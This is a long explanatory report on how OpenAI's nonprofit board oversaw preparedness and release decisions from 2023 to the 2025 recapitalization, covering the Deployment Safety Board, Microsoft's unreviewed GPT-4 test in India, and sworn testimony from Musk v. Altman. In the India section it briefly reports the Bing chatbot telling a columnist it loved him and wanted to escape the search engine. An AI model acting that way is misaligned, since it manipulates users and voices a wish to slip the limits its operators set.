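# Board oversight of OpenAI's preparedness decisions, from 2023 to the 2025 recapitalization

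## Who controlled OpenAI, and what could its board decide about safety?

A charity controls OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, and the charity's directors oversee how the company handles the dangers of its models. In December 2023 OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and deciding what must happen before staff develop it further or release it. Executives make these decisions first, but OpenAI promised in the framework that the board could reverse them. A month earlier, the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him, so it was unclear how much the board could use this power in practice.

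### The charity and the company beneath it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. But by 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the other founders disagreed, and he left the board in February 2018.

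The for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, followed in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling agreed in advance. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was 100 times their investment. Any returns above the ceiling went to the nonprofit. Most of the staff, then about 100 people, worked for the new company.

The nonprofit kept control through a chain of entities, traced in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* by three scholars of tax and nonprofit law, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024). The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which had the right to run OpenAI LP as its general partner. Investors were limited partners, who supply money and have little say. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board therefore governed the whole structure.

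The nonprofit's position was stronger than a majority shareholder's. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few fundamental transactions, but they do not give managers orders. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by legal scholars, advocates and a former OpenAI employee who were critical of the company's later restructuring, stressed this difference in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, saying that the nonprofit then had "full management control" of the business. OpenAI had not published the operating agreement that listed the nonprofit's powers in detail, so their limits are uncertain. Still, a board with that control could presumably have ordered the company to hold back a dangerous model well before any framework mentioned the possibility.

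### A duty to the mission

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and loyally on behalf of someone else. In an ordinary company, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit has no stockholders and its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation defined those purposes as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. OpenAI usually summarizes them by saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

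In 2019 OpenAI extended this duty to the business. Its contracts put the mission and the principles in the OpenAI Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting this, even at the expense of their own stakes, and the paperwork opened with a prominent warning about it. To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI also announced that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

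A director who voted to delay a profitable model because it seemed dangerous was therefore fulfilling a legal duty, and did not have to show that the delay would eventually make money for investors. But after Altman's dismissal, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the directors, that she had violated her duties by voting to remove him. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, recounts the exchange and counters that Toner's duty was to humanity, not shareholders.

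These duties were hard to enforce. Typically only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach, so the public that the charity exists to benefit cannot sue directly. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could make up for this, given the sums at stake.

### What directors do and what executives do

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and the same rule covers nonprofits unless their certificates of incorporation provide otherwise. Nearly all large organizations are managed "under the direction of" their boards. Directors choose the chief executive, approve long-term plans and major transactions, and monitor management, while executives run the business from day to day. A board's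 strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, after the board's attempt to fire him had failed.

A board's decisions depend on information, most of which comes from the executives it supervises. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, though *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, tells directors to review such information critically. Courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent, so a board can lawfully accept a safety decision based on a summary from the people who made it. Directors also can't use their authority to stop a release if nobody tells them it is coming.

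The outside directors also had little time for oversight. OpenAI's 2023 tax return, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists an average of three hours of work a week for each of them. For Altman and the two other executives on the board, it lists five hours on the nonprofit and 35 on related organizations. These are round numbers on a form, but they show the scale of the difference between overseeing a laboratory part-time and running it.

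A board decides by majority vote, and no director can give the company orders alone. The board may delegate work to a committee of directors, which can then exercise nearly all of the board's powers, as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow. OpenAI's directors used this power in 2024.

### The board in autumn 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board that autumn. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University. *Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, names all six and reports that a majority of them could appoint or remove directors, which left the board answerable only to itself. A majority required four votes, so the three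 outsiders could not remove anyone without the vote of at least one founder.

The board had been larger earlier in 2023. OpenAI's tax return also lists Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd as directors that year, and all three had left by the autumn. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounts that the remaining board dismissed Altman on November 17 for a lack of "consistent candor" with the directors. Altman was then reinstated, and by the end of December OpenAI had three voting directors: D'Angelo and two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers.

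### Preparedness decisions

A preparedness decision is a decision under the Preparedness Framework, such as which risk level a model has reached, whether its safeguards suffice, or whether OpenAI may release it. For example, if testers find that a new model gives people with little training real help toward making a biological weapon, OpenAI has to judge how serious that help is and whether refusals and user monitoring reduce the danger enough for a release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive and those the chief executive designates, then decides. The board becomes involved only after that decision. The early judgment about risk matters a lot because directors have little reason to look at the safeguards of a model that Leadership has rated as fairly harmless.

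The arrangements for overseeing these decisions changed repeatedly within two years.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the board's oversight |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, then reinstates him within days | Most of the directors who dismissed him leave |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework | Leadership decides, and the board may reverse |
| March 2024 | Altman rejoins the board, along with three new directors | The board grows from three voting members to seven |
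| May 2024 | The board forms a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The committee, with Altman on it, advises the full board |
| September 2024 | The SSC becomes an oversight committee | Executives no longer sit on it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes the second Preparedness Framework | New rules replace those of December 2023 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its recapitalization, after agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware | The SSC stays with the nonprofit and may halt releases |

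The last row shows the largest legal change. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and the nonprofit gave up managing it. According to the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit kept control of safety and security decisions and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but otherwise lost control.

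### Musk v. Altman and the weight of the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's boardroom comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. He alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a commercial business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to dismantle the for-profit company. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. Over three weeks, the jury heard from witnesses including Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor, and lawyers drew on testimony by Toner and McCauley about why they had lost confidence in Altman.

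On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years, while KTVU's *Live updates*, a local broadcaster's log of the trial, gives it as two to three. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft aided a breach. They also did not rule on whether there had been a breach, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept to its mission or who told the truth about safety. Musk's lawyer announced an appeal.

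The testimony is still valuable because witnesses spoke under oath and faced cross-examination, unlike people who write blog posts or give interviews. But many of the witnesses also had a lot at stake. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, acknowledged in court that he held a stake in the company worth more than $50 million. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit over safety, and he was in effect vouching for his own committee's work. Testimony is the strongest evidence when it goes against the witness's interest or when people on opposite sides agree. Lawyers' questions are not evidence, as the judge reminded the jury. For example, when Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", Altman answered that he was not aware of it in those words. The evidence on that point is McCauley's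 own testimony rather than the lawyer's version of it.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to consider their brief against the restructuring. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to staff. Markov had interests on both sides of the case. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

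Company statements are good evidence of what OpenAI promised and when, but much weaker evidence that it kept those promises. Documents with legal consequences deserve more trust. Altman signed the 2023 tax return under penalties of perjury, and the attorneys general can go to court over the 2025 agreements. Some of the most important documents are not public, including one dated September 2024 that apparently defines the SSC's powers.

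Press accounts fill many of the gaps, especially for 2023, when hardly anyone involved would speak on the record. They are most reliable where reporters name their sources or where sworn testimony later matched the story. KTVU's courtroom log is a reporter's notes, not an official transcript, so its quotations may be slightly off.

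## What part did Microsoft have in reviewing releases and in OpenAI's boardroom?

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it reviewed its most capable models jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor and main supplier of computing power. The companies did this through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was meant to approve major releases in advance. The DSB was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors. Microsoft also had a non-voting observer at the nonprofit board's meetings for some months after the crisis of November 2023.

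### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft gave the most detailed public description of the DSB in a policy update for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or public commitment called for such reviews. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the DSB before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as a search engine. Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were, so outsiders can't tell exactly which releases needed approval. Even insiders disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, needed it.

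For each review, staff at the two companies prepared detailed files on how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The files covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outside experts where the companies thought them appropriate. The DSB also considered the model's capabilities. Microsoft says the DSB reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

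Microsoft then carried out a second review, of the model as part of a finished product. OpenAI had no stated role in it. A product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks. Those in Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, included content filters and a limit on the number of exchanges per conversation.

Microsoft did not name the DSB's members, although the same document named the two executives who chaired its internal Responsible AI Council, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott. Neither company appears to have published the DSB's voting rules. This is a serious gap because the rules determine how much power each company had. If both had to agree, each could veto the other's releases. If a simple majority was enough, the company with more members could approve releases without the other's agreement.

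The nonprofit's directors had no role in the process as Microsoft described it. They could presumably have stopped an OpenAI release that the DSB had approved, but they had no authority over Microsoft, which had a license to use OpenAI's models in its own products. If Microsoft released a model too early, the directors first had to find out about the release, and could then rely only on whatever contractual rights OpenAI had.

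### The release in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, before OpenAI had released the model and before the DSB had approved the test. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users did not know which model they were talking to. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in The New Yorker in April 2026, in an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes their findings.

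Some of those users may have had unpleasant conversations with it. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently run into trouble with the chatbot months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. One user complained in November 2022. The answers that user received may have come from a model older than GPT-4, since Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models".

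The nonprofit's board learned of the test by chance, when someone informally told Tasha McCauley, an outside director, about it after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. In a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the 2026 trial, Helen Toner confirmed in sworn testimony that the board had learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the DSB's approval. She added that she "was used to the board not being informed about things", according to *Musk v. Altman*, a report on the seventh day of the trial by the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

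It is less clear what Altman knew at the time of that meeting. According to Madhyamam Online, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test when it began. This seems to conflict with the claim that OpenAI had advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff or Microsoft ignored it without telling anyone. If Altman had not yet heard about the test, he was not hiding it from the directors. But someone who knew about it was willing to tell McCauley, and it would also have been a problem if the chief executive did not know. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

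The public learned of the test in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. He said the DSB found out about it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4. After the article came out, he told the newspaper that Microsoft had looked into it further and found that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model. He acknowledged that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said it approved them later.

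Madhyamam Online seems to be mistaken in placing this reversal after the New Yorker article of 2026, because two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, had already described it in a letter to Altman in 2024. Earlier, in its paper for the 2023 summit, Microsoft had cited GPT-4 as an example of a model reviewed by the DSB. This was true of the later release, but readers would have assumed that the review came before the public used the model.

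Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that the risk from the release in India was small but that the precedent mattered. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and her statement that the risk was small is more believable because it did not help their case. GPT-4 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so skipping the review probably did little damage. The precedent is the stronger criticism, because a review that a company can skip when it is in a hurry will not offer much protection when a model is dangerous, and people may only learn that a model is dangerous by reviewing it.

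### An outside check or a commercial partner?

The DSB was arguably a check on OpenAI. Altman could overrule his own staff but had no authority over Microsoft's. Microsoft also had its own rules on responsible AI, as well as customers and a reputation to protect. Toner, who had little reason to flatter OpenAI, testified that the DSB's procedures became "less slapdash" while she was on the company's board. The DSB also existed more than two years before the Preparedness Framework, when OpenAI had no published rules of this kind.

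But Microsoft also made money from the releases it was reviewing. It had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and was building a search engine around GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI's directors approved a deal in which Microsoft invested another $10 billion and gained greater rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. A reviewer with these interests might still object to a model that could embarrass it, but it would be a poor judge of whether an uncertain danger to the public justified giving up a large commercial opportunity.

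With GPT-4, OpenAI seems to have been more cautious than Microsoft. Besides advising against the test in India, it warned Microsoft about putting the early model into Bing Chat because of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched the product anyway. OpenAI may also have had commercial motives, since Bing Chat competed with ChatGPT. Even so, Microsoft was the company that needed restraining in this case, and the DSB did not restrain it.

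The evidence therefore favors the less flattering view, although it comes mostly from one episode. Microsoft broke the procedure it had helped write, and there is no public sign that it faced consequences. OpenAI could not easily impose any because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. The DSB may have improved OpenAI's own releases by making staff document the risks, but nobody has publicly described a case in which Microsoft's side stopped a release that OpenAI wanted.

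### A seat without a vote

Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board when the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it reportedly heard the news only minutes before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. On November 29, OpenAI confirmed Altman's return and its new board, and announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. In January 2024, Bloomberg identified the observer as Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who managed technology and research partnerships.

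A board observer may attend meetings and read the directors' papers, including confidential ones, but cannot vote, including on the choice of directors. A contract usually establishes the position, and the board can often ask the observer to leave while it takes legal advice or discusses a conflict of interest. OpenAI did not publish the terms of Microsoft's observer seat.

Observers also differ from directors in that they normally have no duty to the charity's mission and remain loyal to the company that sent them. A federal appeals court relied partly on this difference in *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), when it held that two observers were not equivalent to directors under securities law. They could not vote, shareholders could not vote them out, and they were loyal to the firm that had placed them on the board.

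Microsoft therefore gained information from the seat but no formal power over safety. If the directors had met to discuss using their power under the December 2023 framework to reverse the release of a risky model, Templeton could not have blocked the decision. But unless they had asked her to leave, Microsoft would have known about their doubts before they acted, and could have lobbied them or prepared a response. Directors may also speak less freely in front of OpenAI's largest investor. There is no public evidence that any of this happened, and Microsoft could also have used its knowledge to warn the board about problems that OpenAI's executives had left out.

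Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It told OpenAI in a letter that it had accepted the role while the board was rebuilding, that the new board had made good progress, and that an observer was no longer necessary. Apple, which had just agreed to put ChatGPT on its devices, had been expected to get a similar seat but did not take one. OpenAI said it would have no more observers and that its chief financial officer would instead meet regularly with important partners and investors. Microsoft would now get its information from OpenAI's executives and would no longer hear the directors' discussions.

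Microsoft did not mention competition law in its explanation, but authorities in three jurisdictions had been examining the partnership. Companies normally have to submit a merger for review, and regulators wanted to know whether Microsoft's investment had given it similar influence over OpenAI without a merger. A seat in the boardroom, even without a vote, can count as evidence of influence. The UK Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on the partnership in December 2023, just over a week after OpenAI announced the observer. In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether the investment fell under its merger rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered both companies to provide information about their dealings.

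The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that this scrutiny contributed to Microsoft's departure. The European Commission had already decided in late June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, although it was still asking about exclusivity terms. The British and American inquiries were still open when Microsoft left. Meyer (2024) welcomed the change in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*. The British authority closed its case in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to investigate.

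Microsoft still had influence after giving up its observer seat, because most of that influence came from its money, computing power and rights to the models. But the nonprofit's board could now discuss safety without a commercial partner listening. Microsoft had no observer in the boardroom when OpenAI turned the Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee two months later.

### What Microsoft kept after October 2025

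OpenAI had to settle Microsoft's position before it could complete its recapitalization. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, in which Microsoft (2025) referred to a "shared commitment to safety" but gave no terms. They announced the final agreement on October 28, the day the recapitalization closed. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, in the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that Microsoft kept most of what it had valued in the partnership.

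The stake did not give Microsoft the power to appoint directors, which the nonprofit holds through its special Class N shares. Microsoft does have legal rights as a large stockholder, such as one under Delaware law that lets stockholders who together hold at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue to make its directors balance profit against the company's public purpose. But Microsoft would have trouble using this right to force the release of a risky model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the corporation's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.

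The agreement also changed what happens if OpenAI declares that it has built AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover AGI systems, so the board could, at least in principle, cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most powerful technology. Under the October agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

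The panel checks, for commercial purposes, whether a system meets the definition of AGI. Its finding affects research rights and payments between the companies. It has no stated role in judging whether the system is safe to release, and the companies did not say who would choose its members. It matters more for the board's oversight that a declaration of AGI no longer ends Microsoft's access to the models. The directors lost a possible way, though a crude one they had never used, to keep a very capable model from a partner that might use it too soon.

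Microsoft also has a financial interest in whether OpenAI achieves AGI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the 2025 recapitalization expanded Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's future revenue if it does. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour as an expert witness and that Microsoft's lawyer challenged his ability to value the technology. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), a news brief from April 27, describes a later amendment meant to simplify the partnership, so the October 2025 terms, including those on the panel, may have changed.

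Nothing public appears to show that the DSB still reviews models. Toner said in her deposition that she remained worried about its "fragility", which suggests she thought it still existed, but she had left the board in November 2023 and may not have had current information. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safety measures by stage: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse after release. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee now holds the right to halt a release.

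That right may not cover a repeat of what happened in India. The committee oversees the safety practices of OpenAI Group PBC and its "controlled affiliates", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, and Microsoft is not one of them. The committee might be able to stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a model, if the companies' contract allows it. Once Microsoft has the model, the directors would have to rely on the contract's guardrails, which the companies have not published.

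## What did the board know about safety processes before November 2023?

Before November 2023, the outside directors of OpenAI's nonprofit knew little about the company's safety reviews beyond what Altman told them. The India test, which McCauley heard about by chance, was one of several episodes that made them doubt him. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, accused Altman of dishonesty in sworn testimony, which he denies. Several directors agree that they had no warning of ChatGPT's release, but the evidence about a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is weaker because most of what they knew about it came from Murati.

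### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2024). She added under oath that she had seen screenshots there, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Piedmont Exedra reported her remark about being used to the board knowing little as referring to the release of "ChatGPT-4", but this seems to be a mistake, since The Verge's version matches what she said in 2024.

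Two other former directors support her. McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, and Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, said the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about it. Altman and Brockman were directors too, so Zilis presumably meant only the outside directors. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. The Verge's reporters also noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from her deposition. But she sent Altman a friendly message after his dismissal, and her account of the launch agrees with those of two people who have no such tie to Musk.

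Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, answered Toner in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports them saying that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for eight months and that ChatGPT was only a research project. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Altman hid a dangerous new model, since boards don't usually approve every product and he may not have expected this one to matter much. The episode is better evidence that the board lacked a procedure than that Altman deceived it, and the reply is weaker on that complaint about oversight. A free chatbot put the model in front of far more people, and the directors of a charity responsible for its effects had no routine that would have told them so.

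### Three changes to GPT-4

Altman's alleged statement about GPT-4 is more serious because it directly concerned a safety review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes the account of Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed insiders for a book about Altman. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, and that Toner later learned the DSB had approved only one.

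Toner had already made this charge in more general terms. In the podcast interview, excerpted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information on multiple occasions, including about safety processes. In her deposition, she said he did not give directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

If Hagey's account is right, the directors believed that two features had passed a review when they had not. This doesn't show that Altman lied, because he could have confused approved features with ones still under review, or repeated a staff member's mistake. The directors came to favor a harsher explanation because they thought they saw a pattern, so the case for deliberate deception here depends partly on the strength of the evidence from other incidents.

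### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The best-documented dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she found out by asking Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel and whose account did not match Altman's. To be safe, Murati then made sure that the DSB reviewed the model. Peters does not name the model, but Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo.

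Toner, by contrast, testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without DSB review, after Altman told the board that the model didn't need one. Both accounts could be right if the review came after the release, or Toner may not have known what Murati had arranged. Murati is the better witness here because she says she sent the model for review herself, while Toner depended on what others told her. If Murati is right, Toner was mistaken about whether the review had taken place, even though she was worried enough about the matter to help remove Altman as chief executive.

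It is also less certain what Altman told the directors than what he told Murati. Murati testified that he cited the lawyers in a private conversation with her. Toner testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that he told the board no review was necessary. He could have believed that, since people inside OpenAI disagreed about whether the model met the threshold. McCauley did connect the legal department to the false claim, according to the Business Insider report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. But the claim about the lawyers matters whoever heard it, because a director who believes the company's lawyers have found no need for a review has little reason to ask anything more.

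According to the same Business Insider report, McCauley said the disputed review was due before the model's "launch in India". This merges two events about a year apart, Microsoft's 2022 test in India and OpenAI's release of its own updated model, GPT-4 Turbo. The complaints are that Altman didn't tell the board about the test and that he said something false in connection with the GPT-4 Turbo release. Witnesses described the two matters separately. Rosie Campbell testified about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing, and Murati testified about a conversation concerning OpenAI's legal advice. Readers who merge the two could wrongly conclude that Altman invented legal advice to excuse Microsoft's test.

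Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also asked David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. He is probably right about the principle, but he was not giving evidence about what happened, and Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption that there was no review. The narrower charge, that Altman misrepresented the lawyers' view, still stands. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it was "not crazy" to skip the DSB for this model but "highly unacceptable" to lie about the lawyer's opinion, and he believed that Altman deserved to lose his job.

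### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The directors also found that they had misunderstood Altman's financial position. He personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. According to Hagey's reporting, recounted in Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was wrong with how the fund distributed its money. The board took months more to establish that Altman was the owner. Toner complained that he had not disclosed his ownership while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

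Altman said he did not benefit from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. Even if that was true, the board needed to know about the arrangement, because it could not properly apply OpenAI's 2019 limits on voting by directors with financial stakes if it had to take each director's word about what he owned.

Some evidence also favors Altman. He testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Zilis partly confirmed this while criticizing him. She said that when the board considered buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, both men disclosed their interests and did not vote. She thought the deal was a strange bet on an unproven technology, but by her account the board had the facts it needed to question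 it.

### Sutskever's documents

In autumn 2023 Sutskever approached Toner with serious concerns about Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about the problem for about a year. After further discussions, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

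In a deposition on October 1, 2025, partly reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified that he wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever wanted the directors to dismiss Altman. He also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman.

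Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. One section had the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever closely about it. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, but his knowledge was secondhand.

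Other parts of the memo had even weaker support. Sutskever wrote that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check with Lightcap. He also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and it had not occurred to him to ask Brockman. He told Eddy that he had "fully believed" what Murati gave him, and that he had since learned that secondhand knowledge calls for further investigation.

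These admissions make the agreement among witnesses weaker evidence. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all accused Altman of dishonesty about GPT-4 Turbo, but their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever got his information from Murati, and Toner and McCauley had his memo. Murati also voiced doubts about Altman's leadership directly to board members, so they did not hear everything through Sutskever. But the public evidence for the central fact, that Kwon had not said what Altman claimed, is mainly Murati's account of a conversation with Kwon.

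Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the DSB had reviewed one of OpenAI's most important models, even though he worked at the company full-time and led its research. An outside director who spent a few hours a week on the job was much less likely to know.

Altman also allegedly misled one director about another. He objected to an October 2023 paper, co-written by Toner, that included criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, he then misrepresented McCauley's position on removing Toner to another director. Mowshowitz, drawing on Hagey, identifies that director as Sutskever and writes that McCauley had not said what Altman attributed to her. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported Toner's removal. The directors could expose this kind of falsehood by talking to one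 another, and it probably made them less willing to trust Altman on matters that were harder to check.

### Altman's answer and the limits of the testimony

When Altman testified on May 12, 2026, Molo listed the four witnesses and asked whether he agreed with their assessments. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," DW reported.

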